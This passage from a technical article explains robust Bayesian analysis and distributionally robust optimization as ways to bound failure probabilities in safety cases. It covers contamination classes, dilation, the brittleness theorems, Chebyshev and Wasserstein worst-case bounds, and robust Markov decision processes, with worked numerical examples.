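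The other way is a density ratio class, which contains every prior whose density, before it is rescaled to total one, lies between a lower and an upper function. If the lower function is the nominal density and the upper function is k times that density, the odds of any claim can rise or fall by at most a factor of k. This holds both before and after the data arrive, because updating multiplies both functions by the same likelihood. *Robust Bayesian methods using amortized simulation-based inference* (2025) cites a 1992 proof by Larry Wasserman that only this class keeps its form both under updating and when the analyst averages out some of the unknowns. In the test example, k would have to be about 31 for the bound to reach 62 percent.

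An analyst may instead fix only a few features of the prior, such as its mean or a quantile, and allow every prior that has them. Conservative Bayesian inference in reliability engineering works this way. If the analyst fixes only an even chance that p exceeds 0.001, the upper bound on that chance is still 50 percent after the tests. The worst prior puts half its weight just above 0.001 and half just below, and passing the tests is almost equally likely at either value. Fixing only the mean, at 0.5, raises the upper bound to 100 percent. One prior with that mean puts about half its weight just above 0.001 and the rest on p = 1. The first pass rules out p = 1, so under this prior the system is then certain to miss the requirement.

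All of these classes assume that the tests are independent and that p is the same in each. To allow for a wrong likelihood, an analyst can contaminate the distribution of the data in the same way as the prior, as *Credal Learning Theory* (2024) does. Suppose the test rig has a 1 percent chance of being defective, in which case its results can follow any pattern. In the worst case, a defective rig registers a pass every time if p exceeds 0.001. With the uniform prior, the upper bound on the probability of A is then 97 percent. The bound is this high because the prior gave A a probability of 99.9 percent before the tests, and passes from a rig that cannot register failures do not lower that probability.

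| What may vary | Lower probability that p > 0.001 | Upper probability that p > 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (uniform prior) | 0.050 | 0.050 |
| Prior density, by a factor of 2 | 0.025 | 0.095 |
| Prior density, by a factor of 10 | 0.005 | 0.34 |
| 1 percent of the prior, non-rising density | 0.002 | 0.050 |
| 1 percent of the prior, any distribution | 0.002 | 0.62 |
| Everything but the prior mean of 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
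| 1 percent of the data distribution | 0.048 | 0.97 |

More testing reduces the 62 percent but not the 97 percent, which would be above 99 percent after 30,000 passes on the same rig. Jewson (2026) states in *Bayesian inference under model misspecification* that the influence of the prior fades as data accumulate, whereas more data generally cannot repair a wrong likelihood. *Posterior and Likelihood Sensitivity in Bayesian Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) reaches a similar result for decisions: sensitivity to the posterior vanishes once the parameters are known, but sensitivity to the likelihood remains. Yet Jewson reports that formal analyses of the likelihood are rare, and cites one from 1991 as the most extensive. A safety bound from robust Bayesian analysis therefore usually covers only error from the prior, which more testing would have reduced anyway.

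### Dilation

Evidence can also widen the interval for a claim. *Higher Order Imprecise Probabilities and Statistical Testing* (2021) gives an example with two coins, one fair and one of completely unknown bias. Let p be the chance that the second coin lands heads. The chance that the two coins match is

½ × p + ½ × (1 − p) = ½,

whatever p is. If someone then sees that the fair coin landed heads, the chance of a match is p, which may be anything from 0 to 1. If it landed tails, the chance is 1 − p, which may also be anything from 0 to 1. A precise probability of one half becomes a vacuous interval whichever way the coin lands.

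Statisticians call this dilation. *On the Local Lipschitz Stability of Bayesian Inverse Problems* (Sprungk, 2019) defines it as a posterior range that contains the prior range and is larger. Under 1 percent contamination by any distribution, the 3,000 tests moved the interval for A from 0.989–0.999 to 0.002–0.62. The new interval is much wider, but this isn't dilation in Sprungk's sense because the new interval lies entirely below the old one.

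In dilation, new data raise the upper bound, which errs on the side of caution. Dilation is easy to confuse with probability dilution, the problem in satellite tracking, which has the opposite effect on a safety claim.

The wider interval in the coin example is correct. Before the toss, the fair coin cancelled out the unknown bias of the other coin, and seeing the result removed that cancellation. Gong and Meng describe a clinical trial with the same structure. Two patients receive two treatments at random, so each has an even chance of improving more than the other. Once the assignment is known, that chance depends entirely on which treatment is better, which is unknown.

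Dilation still makes planning awkward. Suppose a rule allows an action only if the chance of a match is at most 60 percent. The rule permits the action now, but everyone can foresee that it will forbid the action after the toss. Other updating rules exist, including some that keep plans consistent over time. Gong and Meng compare two alternatives, Dempster's rule and the geometric rule, and find that the same evidence can widen an interval under one and narrow it under the other. They conclude that choosing a rule requires judgement about the problem at hand.

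### The brittleness theorems

Owhadi, Scovel and Sullivan (2015), in *On the Brittleness of Bayesian Inference*, found an extreme form of dilation. The unknown in their setting is the whole distribution of some measured quantity X, so a prior is a probability distribution over the possible distributions of X. An analyst might want to know how likely X is to exceed a safety margin. The analyst has any number of independent measurements of X, each known to within a precision δ.

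One theorem shows how much small errors in the model can change a Bayesian conclusion. It starts with an ordinary Bayesian model and allows each distribution in it to be replaced by any other within a distance α. This can be the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. It can also be the Prokhorov distance, which also treats two distributions as close if one can be turned into the other by moving probability a short way. The theorem assumes only that the model puts no appreciable probability on arbitrarily small regions. Then, however small α is, if the measurements are precise enough, the posterior values from the allowed models cover the entire range that the quantity of interest could take under the original prior. This holds for any number of measurements, whatever their values.

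In the other theorem, X lies between 0 and 1, and the analyst specifies a prior for its first k moments (the averages of X, X² and so on up to Xᵏ) but leaves everything else open. Under weak conditions, sufficiently precise data widen the posterior range for the mean of X to the whole interval from 0 to 1. This holds for any finite k.

Two models show the mechanism. In both, a parameter between 0 and 1 has a uniform prior, and a high parameter means X tends to be near 1. The single measurement is 0.5. Model b is the same as model a, except that when the parameter is below 0.999, the density of X is a billion times lower in a narrow gap around 0.5. The gap can be so narrow that no realistic test would distinguish the models. Both give a mean of about 0.5 before the measurement. Afterwards, model a still gives 0.5, but model b gives nearly 1, because only parameters above 0.999 make the measurement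 at all likely.

The precision in these theorems matters a great deal. Owhadi and colleagues give an explicit bound for a single measurement when the prior on the k moments is uniform. The upper posterior mean is at least

1 − 4e(2kδ/e)^(1/(2k+1)).

With one moment specified, this formula guarantees an upper value of at least 0.9 once δ falls to about one millionth. The same guarantee requires a δ of about 3 × 10⁻¹⁵ with three moments and about 2 × 10⁻⁴⁴ with ten, which is far more precise than any instrument. The formula gives only a lower limit on the upper value, so brittleness may begin at coarser precision. But it gives no reason to expect total brittleness from ordinary measurements when the analyst specifies many moments.

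The theorems rule out basing a safety guarantee on the upper bound obtained by drawing a small total variation ball around a trusted Bayesian model and updating every model in it on precise data. They don't show that the trusted model's own answer is wrong, and they don't affect bounds that hold for every distribution the priors allow, because conditioning only reweights those distributions. If engineers know that X has a mean of at most 3/8, the chance that it exceeds 3/4 is at most one half by Markov's inequality, and no data can raise that bound. If they know only that the mean averages 3/8 over the prior, the upper bound is also one half before the data, but it goes to 1 afterwards.

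### Can the analyst exclude the worst priors?

One reply is to vary only finitely many parameters. Owhadi and colleagues agree that the method is robust in that case, and also when the data have finitely many possible outcomes. Their example is a bag of 102 coins, one of which always lands heads. A coin drawn at random lands heads ten times in a row. If the other coins are slightly biased and the analyst has miscounted them, the probability that the drawn coin is the one that always lands heads is 0.912 instead of 0.925. Robustness of this kind depends on the true process being in the family that the parameters describe, an assumption that the larger set was supposed to relax.

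A more obvious complaint is that model b is contrived, because its author had to know the measurement to place the gap. Owhadi, Scovel and Sullivan (2013), in *Brittleness of Bayesian Inference Under Finite Information in a Continuous World*, answer that worst priors depend on the data in every robust Bayesian analysis. This is also true of the 3,000 tests, where nine failures would have moved the worst contamination from 0.001 to 0.003.

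Owhadi and colleagues then tried excluding priors that make the data too improbable. They required every distribution to give the data a probability within a factor c of some reference value. In the safety margin example, where the upper bound starts at one half, the bound after precise data is

1 / (1 + 1/c²).

With c = 1, the bound stays at one half, but the data are equally likely under every distribution, so nobody can learn anything from them. The bound is 0.8 with c = 2 and 0.99 with c = 10. If the limit applies to each measurement separately, the exponent grows with the number of measurements. With a tolerance of 10 percent per measurement, the bound is 0.87 after ten measurements and more than 0.999 after fifty. Owhadi and colleagues conclude that learning and robustness conflict. Their calculation supports this for a class restricted only by how probable the data are, but other restrictions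 can do better, as requiring a non-rising density did in the test example.

The statistician Christian Hennig suggested a restriction of this kind when commenting on Owhadi and Scovel in *On the Brittleness of Bayesian Inference*, an online update to the article of the same name. He proposed requiring densities to be smooth or single-peaked, which would rule out sudden gaps. Owhadi and Scovel's reply turned to a different kind of analysis and did not refute the suggestion for fixed data. Smoothness is a promising restriction where physics supports it, but in a safety case it is one more premise that needs evidence.

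### Bounds computed before the data are seen

Owhadi and Scovel had in mind a different analysis, which does not depend on particular data. It measures how much the distribution of possible posteriors changes when the prior changes slightly and the data vary at random. Another kind of brittleness appears here. If the prior gives no weight to the true process, the posterior never converges on it, but under a nearly identical prior that gives it a tiny weight, the posterior eventually does.

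In the earlier example, the candidate failure rates are 0.01 and 0.2, and the true rate is 0.05. If the analyst adds 0.05 as a third candidate with a prior weight of one in a million, it typically overtakes the 0.01 candidate after about 320 trials. Changing the prior by only a millionth therefore leads the analyst to the right answer instead of a fivefold understatement of the risk.

Hennig thought this unremarkable, since no sensible analyst gives zero weight to a serious possibility. Owhadi and Scovel accept the point when the parameter space is bounded and the model contains the truth. They say that if the model is misspecified, even a smooth and reasonable-looking prior lacks this kind of robustness. Hennig's reply therefore addresses careless choices of prior, but it doesn't help an analyst who never thought of the true process.

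### Stricter notions of closeness

Model b counts as close to model a because total variation averages over all possible measurements, and the gap affects very few of them. Relative entropy, which determines where a posterior settles, doesn't exclude model b either. It is only about 20 times the probability that model a gives to the gap, so it stays small when the gap is narrow. *Robust Bayesian Inference via Variational Approximations of Generalized Rho-Posteriors* (2026) describes a deeper mismatch, which is that robustness requires stability under small changes in total variation, whereas the standard proofs that posteriors converge rely on closeness in relative entropy, a much stronger condition.

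Sprungk restores stability by measuring the distance between the likelihoods at each possible data set, averaged over the prior. Model b is far from model a under this distance because their likelihoods differ greatly at 0.5. The total variation distance between the two posteriors is at most the distance between the likelihoods divided by Z. A similar bound, with an extra factor of two, holds for a change in the prior.

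The bound is weak because it divides by Z, which shrinks as data accumulate. In the test example, a 1 percent change in the prior gives a bound of 2 × 0.01 × 3,001, or about 60, even though the difference between two probabilities cannot exceed 1. The bound would guarantee a change of at most five percentage points only if the prior were correct to within one part in 100,000. Sprungk's result proves that posteriors are stable in principle, but also confirms that they become more sensitive as the data become more informative.

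Owhadi and Scovel also accept coarse recording of the data as a remedy. If the analyst divides the range of X into wide enough bins, narrow gaps no longer matter and the brittleness goes away, but the posterior may no longer converge to the exact truth. This is often acceptable for a safety limit, because an engineer who needs to know whether a load exceeds a margin rarely needs the load's exact value.

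### Tempered and generalized posteriors

Many statisticians now respond to misspecification by changing Bayes' rule instead of widening the set of priors. Jewson reviews these methods. A tempered posterior raises the likelihood to a power w, usually below 1, so the data count for less. A coarsened posterior conditions on the data falling near the observed values. Generalized posteriors, also called Gibbs posteriors, replace the likelihood with another measure of fit, often one that gives outliers less influence.

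With w = ½, the 3,000 passes count as 1,500, and the posterior probability that p exceeds 0.001 rises from 5 to 22 percent. This result is more cautious, but it is still a single number that depends on the prior. Contaminating the prior by 1 percent would raise the upper bound on that probability to 82 percent. Tempering also does not move the answer towards the truth. With the two wrong candidates of 0.01 and 0.2, it reduces the odds in favour of 0.01 after 100 trials from 193:1 to about 14:1, but after 1,000 trials the tempered odds are still about 270 billion to 1.

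Changing the measure of fit can change the conclusion. *A theoretical framework for M-posteriors* (2025) finds that the influence of outliers depends mainly on the model or loss function, and much less on the prior. But Jewson warns that nothing guarantees that the spread of a generalized posterior is meaningful. Multiplying the loss by a constant changes the stated uncertainty but not the best-fitting value, so analysts have to calibrate the scale, usually against how estimates would vary over repeated samples. That calibration does not account for differences in weather between the test site and a deployment site.

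An analyst can also apply robust Bayesian analysis to these newer posteriors by varying w or the loss along with the prior. Odnoblyudova, Dellaporta and Briol (2026), in *A computationally-tractable measure of global sensitivity for sampling-based Bayesian inference*, report that practitioners rarely run such an analysis over a whole class, mainly because of the computation required. Most try a few variants, which can miss plausible alternatives that lead to very different conclusions. The paper's measure needs only one set of samples from the nominal posterior and bounds how far the posterior mean and variance can move. It requires every alternative to have a smooth density over the same range of values as the nominal posterior, so it doesn't cover the point mass just above 0.001 that raised the bound to 62 percent.

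## How does distributionally robust optimization compute a worst case?

Distributionally robust optimization uses a set of distributions over outcomes, rather than a set of priors, and chooses a decision based on the worst case in that set. The set usually contains infinitely many distributions, but for many losses an analyst can find the worst one by solving a finite problem. The result depends heavily on how the analyst defines the set, and some popular sets cannot represent a failure that has never appeared in the data.

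### Choosing against the worst distribution

Let x be the decision, Z the uncertain outcome and ℓ(x, Z) the loss. An analyst who knew the distribution P of Z would choose the x with the smallest expected loss. Distributionally robust optimization replaces P with an ambiguity set K and solves

minimize over x: the maximum over P in K of E_P[ℓ(x, Z)].

This is the maximin rule written in terms of losses. Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, credit the approach to Herbert Scarf, who asked in 1958 how much stock a seller should order when only the mean and variance of demand are known. Rahimian and Mehrotra (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, place it between two older methods, stochastic optimization and robust optimization. The problem reduces to stochastic optimization if K contains one distribution, and to robust optimization if K contains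 every distribution on the possible outcomes. Robust optimization guards against the worst outcome, however unlikely it is.

Optimization calls for extra caution. If an engineer estimates the risk of many designs from the same data and picks the one with the lowest estimate, its true risk is likely to be higher than estimated. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn (2015), in *Data-Driven Distributionally Robust Optimization Using the Wasserstein Metric*, call this the optimizer's curse and note that it occurs even when the new data come from the same distribution as the old.

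### How duality makes the search finite

The inner maximum can be hard to compute directly because the unknown is a whole distribution, so the method uses duality to replace it with a search for a few numbers. When the set fixes certain averages, such as the mean and variance, the method has four steps.

1. Take a family of simple functions whose expected values follow from the fixed averages. For a known mean and variance, these are the quadratics a + bz + cz².
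2. Keep only the functions that are at least as large as the loss at every possible outcome z.
3. Compute the expected value of each remaining function. It is the same for every distribution in the set. Since the loss never exceeds the function, the expected loss cannot exceed this value under any of those distributions.
4. Choose the coefficients that make this upper bound as small as possible.

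Every function that passes the second step gives a valid bound, a fact called weak duality. Under fairly mild conditions, the smallest such bound equals the worst case, which is called strong duality. An analyst can confirm this equality in a particular problem by finding a distribution in the set whose expected loss equals the bound.

This is useful for safety because an analyst who stops solving the dual problem early overestimates the risk, whereas one who searches incompletely for bad distributions underestimates it.

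The second step still imposes a condition at each of infinitely many outcomes, but each condition involves a single outcome rather than a whole distribution. *Mathematical Foundations of Robust and Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Zhen, Kuhn and Wiesemann, 2021) derives a pair of finite convex problems for a broad class of losses and sets. Solving one gives the best bound, and solving the other gives a worst-case distribution concentrated on finitely many points. Outside such classes, the dual can be much harder to solve.

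### A known mean and variance

Suppose engineers know the mean and standard deviation of a load but nothing else about its distribution. They want to bound the probability that the load is at least k standard deviations above its mean. Rescale the load so that it has mean 0 and variance 1. The loss is then 1 if z ≥ k and 0 otherwise. Consider the quadratic

q(z) = (kz + 1)² / (1 + k²)².

It is never negative, it equals 1 at z = k, and it keeps rising beyond that point, so it is at least as large as the loss everywhere. Since z has mean 0 and z² has mean 1, the expected value of (kz + 1)² is k² + 1. Therefore

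P(z ≥ k) ≤ (k² + 1) / (1 + k²)² = 1 / (1 + k²).

This is the one-sided Chebyshev bound. It cannot be improved, because the distribution that puts probability 1/(1 + k²) on the point k and the rest on −1/k has mean 0, variance 1 and a tail probability equal to the bound.

At three standard deviations, the worst-case tail probability is 10 percent, compared with 0.135 percent for a normal distribution. The worst case is a distribution that lies three standard deviations above the mean one time in ten and one-third of a standard deviation below it otherwise. Few real loads look like that, and a modest sample would rule it out, but the mean and variance alone do not. Kuhn and colleagues criticize moment sets in general because very different distributions can share the same moments, so the set still contains implausible distributions even when data are plentiful. More data would give more precise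 estimates of the mean and variance but leave the 10 percent unchanged.

Scarf's own result shows how the bound affects a decision. Let a barrier stand a standard deviations above the mean load. Scarf proved that the largest possible expected overflow, in standard deviations, is

½ (√(a² + 1) − a).

Suppose each unit of height costs 1 and each unit of overflow costs 100. A planner who assumes a normal load builds a barrier 2.33 high and expects a total cost of 2.67, but some distribution with the same mean and variance would raise the expected cost to 12.6. The robust planner builds to 4.92, which keeps the expected cost at or below 9.95 for every such distribution. If the load is normal, the robust barrier has an expected cost of 4.92, nearly twice that of the lower barrier.

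The worst distribution in this problem changes with the height of the barrier. Kuhn and colleagues point out that the robust problem therefore does not reduce to an ordinary one with a single pessimistic distribution. An engineer who tests every design against the same stress scenario may miss the worst scenario for the design they finally choose.

### A relative-entropy ball

A second kind of set starts from a nominal distribution P₀ and includes every distribution P whose relative entropy from P₀ is at most r. With r = 0.01, reaching odds of 20 to 1 against P₀ would typically take about 300 observations from a distribution at the edge of the set.

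The dual has a single unknown, λ, however many outcomes there are. The largest expected loss over the ball is

the minimum over λ > 0 of: λr + λ ln E₀[exp(ℓ/λ)],

where E₀ is the expected value under P₀. If the loss is 1 for harm and 0 otherwise, and the nominal probability of harm is p, this becomes

λr + λ ln(1 − p + p e^(1/λ)).

With p = 0.001 and r = 0.01, setting λ = 1 gives a valid bound of 0.0117. The bound is smallest at λ ≈ 0.47, where it is about 0.0082. A deviation that would take hundreds of observations to detect can therefore raise the probability of harm eightfold. The worst distribution multiplies the odds of harm by e^(1/λ), about 8.2, without changing the relative frequencies of the harmful outcomes.

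The increase is proportionally much greater for rarer harms. With the same radius, a nominal probability of one in a million rises to about 1 in 640. Claiming a worst-case probability of one in a million therefore requires either a far smaller radius or a different kind of set.

The worst case depends on the measure of closeness as well as the radius. With a total variation ball of radius 0.01, the worst distribution moves 1 percent of the total probability from harmless outcomes to harmful ones, so a 0.001 probability of harm becomes 0.011, and a one in a million probability becomes just over 0.01.

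A relative-entropy ball has a more serious limitation when the nominal distribution P₀ puts probability 1/N on each of N observations. Relative entropy is infinite if P gives positive probability to an outcome that has zero probability under P₀, so every distribution in the ball only reweights the observed outcomes. If none of 3,000 tests ended in failure, the upper probability of failure is zero for any radius, which is useless as a safety bound.

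Swapping the two distributions in the definition of relative entropy allows new outcomes, but every distribution in the ball must then give positive probability to each observed point, as Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn explain. A true distribution with a density gives zero probability to any single point, so it lies outside the ball whatever the data. The first premise of the robust guarantee, that the ball contains the true distribution, is then certain to be false.

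An analyst can avoid this by centring the ball on a smooth model fitted to the data, or by grouping outcomes into a few categories that all have positive nominal probability. Either choice gives unseen failures some probability, but it comes from the analyst's model and not from the tests.

### A Wasserstein ball

The Wasserstein distance measures closeness by how far probability has to move. Picture one distribution as a pile of sand and the other as the shape the pile should take. A transport plan specifies how much sand goes from each place to each other place. In symbols,

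W(P, Q) = the minimum over all plans of E[‖Z − Z′‖],

where Z follows P, Z′ follows Q, and the plan is their joint distribution. Two distributions can be close even if they have no outcome in common. A point mass at 5.00 and a point mass at 5.01 are only 0.01 apart, whereas their relative entropy is infinite.

For a ball of radius ε around N observations z₁, …, z_N, the largest expected loss is

the minimum over λ ≥ 0 of: λε + (1/N) Σᵢ maxᵤ [ℓ(u) − λ‖u − zᵢ‖],

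where u ranges over all possible outcomes. The number λ acts as a price per unit of distance. Each observation moves to wherever the loss, minus the cost of the journey, is highest. Since u can be any outcome, the worst case can include losses that no test has produced.

The worst-case probability of harm can be calculated by hand. Suppose 100 tests of a structure all stayed below its load limit. Four results were 1, 2, 3 and 4 units below the limit, and the rest were at least 5 units below. With ε = 0.1, the results can be moved by a total of 100 × 0.1 = 10 units. Moving the results closest to the limit first produces the most failures, and moving these four to the limit uses all 10 units. The upper probability of failure is therefore 4/100. The dual gives the same value at λ = 1/4, where it equals 0.025 + 0.015 = 0.04. A relative-entropy ball around the same 100 tests gives an upper probability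 of zero.

The Wasserstein bound therefore uses near misses as evidence, while the relative-entropy bound counts only failures. But the Wasserstein bound treats an unseen outcome as plausible only if it is close to an observed one, on a scale the analyst chose. If the tests recorded loads but not corrosion, a failure caused by corrosion has no meaningful distance from the data.

For some losses, the worst case has a closed form. Kuhn and colleagues show that if the loss is convex, its steepest slope is L and outcomes are unbounded, the worst case is the average loss in the sample plus ε × L. The worst distributions come from moving a tiny share of the probability very far. If the loss grows faster than linearly, such moves make the bound infinite. For example, with all the data at zero and a loss of z², moving a share ε/d of the probability to a distance d changes the distribution by only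 ε in transport distance, but produces an expected loss of εd, which grows without limit as d increases. The bound is finite again if the outcome has a physical limit.

A stricter version of the distance limits how far each observation may move, not just how far they move on average. The worst case is then calculated by finding the highest loss within that limit of each observation and averaging these losses over the sample. Kuhn and colleagues note that adversarial training uses the same quantity when it trains a neural network on slightly altered inputs chosen to make it fail.

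### Robust chance constraints

Safety requirements often limit the probability of an event instead of an average cost. A chance constraint requires a decision x to satisfy

P(harm under x) ≤ α,

and a robust chance constraint requires this for every P in K. The decision may then minimize cost subject to the constraint, so the limit on harm does not have to compete with money in a single objective. Rahimian and Mehrotra distinguish individual constraints, which each cover one condition, from joint constraints, which require several conditions to hold at once. The difference matters because ten individual constraints at 1 percent each could still allow a 10 percent chance that something goes wrong.

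Each kind of set converts the robust constraint into a stricter requirement that the analyst can check without considering the other distributions.

| Set | To guarantee at most 1% | To guarantee at most 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| Normal distribution only | Limit at least 2.33 standard deviations above the mean | 3.09 standard deviations |
| Known mean and variance | 9.95 standard deviations | 31.6 standard deviations |
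| Relative-entropy ball, r = 0.01 | Nominal probability at most 0.0016 | 1.7 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Wasserstein ball, radius ε | Every observation at least 100ε from harm | 1,000ε |

The second row inverts the Chebyshev bound, which gives a margin of √((1 − α)/α) standard deviations. Kuhn and colleagues show that the same margin also bounds the expected shortfall, the average loss in the worst 1 percent of cases. The guarantee therefore limits both how often the rare outcomes occur and how bad they are on average. The researchers also allow for errors in the estimated mean and standard deviation. If the true values may lie up to a distance r from the estimates, the margin grows by r/√α, which is ten times r when α is 1 percent.

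For the relative-entropy ball, Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn cite the result that the robust constraint is equivalent to an ordinary constraint under the nominal distribution with a smaller permitted probability of violation. The table shows how quickly this permitted probability shrinks once α is smaller than the radius. With a radius of 0.01, a 0.1 percent guarantee requires a nominal probability of at most 1.7 × 10⁻⁸. No realistic model could support a figure that small for most systems, so this radius effectively rules out the guarantee.

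The Wasserstein condition in the table is sufficient but not necessary. It holds because, if every observation is at least a distance d from the harmful region, the transport budget can move at most a share ε/d of them into it. The exact bound is also practical to check in many cases. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn prove that when flat surfaces bound the harmful region and distance is suitably defined, the worst-case probability is the optimal value of a linear program.

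### How large must the ball be?

A radius chosen by judgement gives a bound that is conditional on that judgement. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn derive a radius from the sample size instead. They assume that the N observations are independent draws from the true distribution, and that its tails decay at least exponentially fast. For m uncertain quantities, with m other than 2, and enough data, the radius is

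ε = [ln(c₁/β) / (c₂N)]^(1/max{m, 2}),

where c₁ and c₂ are constants that depend on m and on the tails. With probability at least 1 − β over the draw of the data, the ball contains the true distribution. If it does, the true expected loss of the chosen decision is no higher than the worst case that the analyst computed.

This guarantee holds despite the optimizer's curse. Whether the ball contains the true distribution doesn't depend on the decision, so the bound remains valid for a decision chosen using the same data. Raising the confidence level also enlarges the ball only modestly, because the radius depends on β only through a logarithm.

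The number of dimensions is the main obstacle. The table gives the factor by which the sample must grow.

| Uncertain quantities | To halve the radius | To divide the radius by 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 100 |
| 5 | 32 | 100,000 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 10 billion |
| 20 | About 1 million | 10²⁰ |

In one dimension, the ball's radius shrinks at the usual statistical rate. In 20 dimensions, no feasible amount of testing would reduce it much, so a 1 percent guarantee would still require a large distance between the data and harm.

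Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn find the formula too cautious for practical use because its constants make the ball larger than necessary, it doesn't depend on what the data look like, and the bound may hold even if the true distribution lies outside the ball. They recommend choosing the radius by resampling the data or by testing decisions on held-out observations. This usually gives a smaller ball, but their theorem no longer guarantees that it contains the true distribution. Neither method helps if the system will operate under conditions that differ from those in the data.

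### Avoiding the dimension penalty

The penalty arises because a Wasserstein ball protects against more than most problems require. By a theorem of Kantorovich and Rubinstein, the distance between two distributions is the largest difference between their expected values for any function with slope at most 1. In many dimensions there are so many such functions that a sample will estimate some of their expected values badly. But a safety engineer may care about only one loss, and if it is fixed in advance, the error of the sample average typically shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, however many quantities the loss depends on.

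*Structured Ambiguity Sets for Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Chaouach, Oomen and Boskos, 2023) describes a line of work that exploits this by sizing the set for a particular optimization problem, so the radius shrinks at a rate that does not depend on the dimension. The smaller ball probably does not contain the true distribution, but it does not have to, because the analyst proves directly that the bound holds for the losses in that problem. The set is then no longer a general description of what the evidence allows, and an analyst who reuses it to bound another kind of harm has no guarantee. Chaouach and colleagues give examples from control in which a system must solve many problems under the same uncertainty, so a set built for one of them is not enough.

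They instead assume that the uncertain quantities fall into independent groups. The analyst builds a small ball for each group and combines one distribution from each ball by multiplying their probabilities. With ten independent quantities, halving every radius takes 4 times as much data instead of 1,024 times. The confidence levels multiply, so ten balls that each have 99.5 percent confidence give about 95 percent overall.

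Assuming independence is reasonable for robots that face unrelated disturbances, but dangerous for backup systems that might share a cause of failure. If the groups are dependent, the true distribution is outside this set no matter how much data the analyst collects. Chaouach and colleagues also define a larger set that limits the transport in each group without requiring the groups to be independent under every distribution in it. The larger set is convex, which makes its worst case easier to compute for a wider range of losses.

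*Designing Ambiguity Sets for Distributionally Robust Optimization Using Structural Causal Optimal Transport* (2025) assumes independence among background factors instead of among the observed quantities. It uses a structural causal model to express the observed quantities as results of those factors, which allows the quantities to depend on each other. The ambiguity set still shrinks at a rate that avoids the dimension penalty, but the guarantee now requires a correct causal model, and a hidden common cause would invalidate the guarantee.

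*Local-Discrepancy Ambiguity Sets for Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Papagoudis and Boskos, 2026) addresses a different source of caution. An ordinary Wasserstein ball has one transport budget, and in the worst case all of it can go to the region that matters most to the decision. The paper divides the outcomes into regions and gives each its own budget. The dual has the same form as before, except that each region has its own multiplier λ.

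Their example places fire stations in a rectangular city, using 100 past incidents and three regions. At the same 70 percent confidence level, the ordinary ball needed a radius of 0.319, while the regional budgets were 0.1, 0.195 and 0.109. The regional budgets add up to more than 0.319, so the new set is tighter than the ball only in that the worst distribution cannot move as much probability out of any one region. Papagoudis and Boskos set the budgets by simulating from a known family of distributions, so the method's confidence level depends on the true distribution belonging to that family. They leave a general finite-sample guarantee to later work.

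An analyst may also have several kinds of evidence, such as a sample from one source and reliable averages from another. *Efficient Data Fusion in Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) studies sets that combine Wasserstein, divergence and moment sets. The worst case then has to satisfy several complicated conditions at once, so the paper develops approximations that are easier to solve.

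## What changes when a system learns and acts over time?

A system that acts repeatedly needs a bound on harm over its whole period of operation, and a narrow interval for each step can become a very wide one over many steps. Working out the worst case separately at each step keeps planning simple but can overstate the risk. If the system instead updates its set of distributions as evidence arrives, the usual updating rule can lead it to abandon its best plan.

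### Small intervals compound

Suppose a system survives each step of a task with a probability between 0.99 and 0.999. Its chance of surviving 100 steps then lies between 0.99¹⁰⁰ and 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37 and 0.90.

| Steps | Lowest chance of survival | Highest chance of survival |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.999 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| 100 | 0.37 | 0.90 |
| 1,000 | 0.00004 | 0.37 |

To guarantee 99 percent survival over 100 steps, engineers would have to show that the chance of failure at each step is at most about 1 in 10,000.

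The lower bound requires the chance of surviving the next step to be at least 0.99 whatever has happened so far, but the steps need not be independent. If engineers know only that, viewed from the start, the system has at most a 1 percent chance of failing at any particular step, the lower bound on surviving 100 steps is zero. This is because a hidden fault could be certain to strike at one of the 100 steps, with each step equally likely.

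### Robust Markov decision processes

Most systems can respond to danger, for example by slowing down or stopping for repairs. The standard model of such choices is a Markov decision process. It consists of states, actions, rewards r(s, a, s′) and transition probabilities P(s, a, s′), which give the chance of moving to state s′ after taking action a in state s. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and a discount factor γ below 1 makes later rewards count for less. The best value that any policy can achieve from state s satisfies the Bellman equation:

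v(s) = the maximum over a of: Σ P(s, a, s′) [r(s, a, s′) + γ v(s′)],

where the sum runs over the possible next states s′.

In an interval Markov decision process, the analyst knows each transition probability only to within a range, such as an estimate plus or minus ε. A robust Markov decision process allows any set of transition probabilities. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, defines the best policy as the one with the highest worst-case expected reward over the set. If each state and action has its own set K(s, a), the robust Bellman equation is

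v(s) = the maximum over a of: the minimum over P(s, a, ·) in K(s, a) of: Σ P(s, a, s′) [r(s, a, s′) + γ v(s′)].

The inner minimum involves only one state and one action. When intervals bound the transition probabilities, the analyst gives every next state its lowest permitted probability, then assigns the remaining probability to the worst next states first, up to their upper limits. To solve the equation, the analyst starts with any guess for v and applies the right-hand side repeatedly. Each pass multiplies the largest error by at most γ.

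Suppose a machine earns 1 unit a day at full speed and survives each day with a probability between 0.99 and 0.999. At low speed it earns 0.7 and survives with probability 0.998. A broken machine earns nothing more, and the discount factor γ is 0.99. Always running at full speed is worth 1/(1 − 0.99p), where p is the daily chance of survival, which gives a value between 50.3 and 91.0. Always running at low speed is worth 58.4. An analyst who uses the midpoint of p values full speed at 64.7 and chooses it. An analyst who uses the robust Bellman equation chooses low speed, because 58.4 exceeds full speed's worst-case value of 50.3.

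### Rectangularity

The robust Bellman equation assumes that the worst case at one state places no restriction on the worst case at another. This property is called rectangularity because the set of possible transition probabilities is then a product of separate sets, one for each state, as a rectangle is a product of two intervals. Grand-Clément proves that a Bellman equation of this kind gives the right value for every choice of rewards, starting state and discount factor only if the set is rectangular across states once all mixtures of its transition probabilities are added. Without rectangularity, even finding the worst case for one fixed policy can be computationally intractable.

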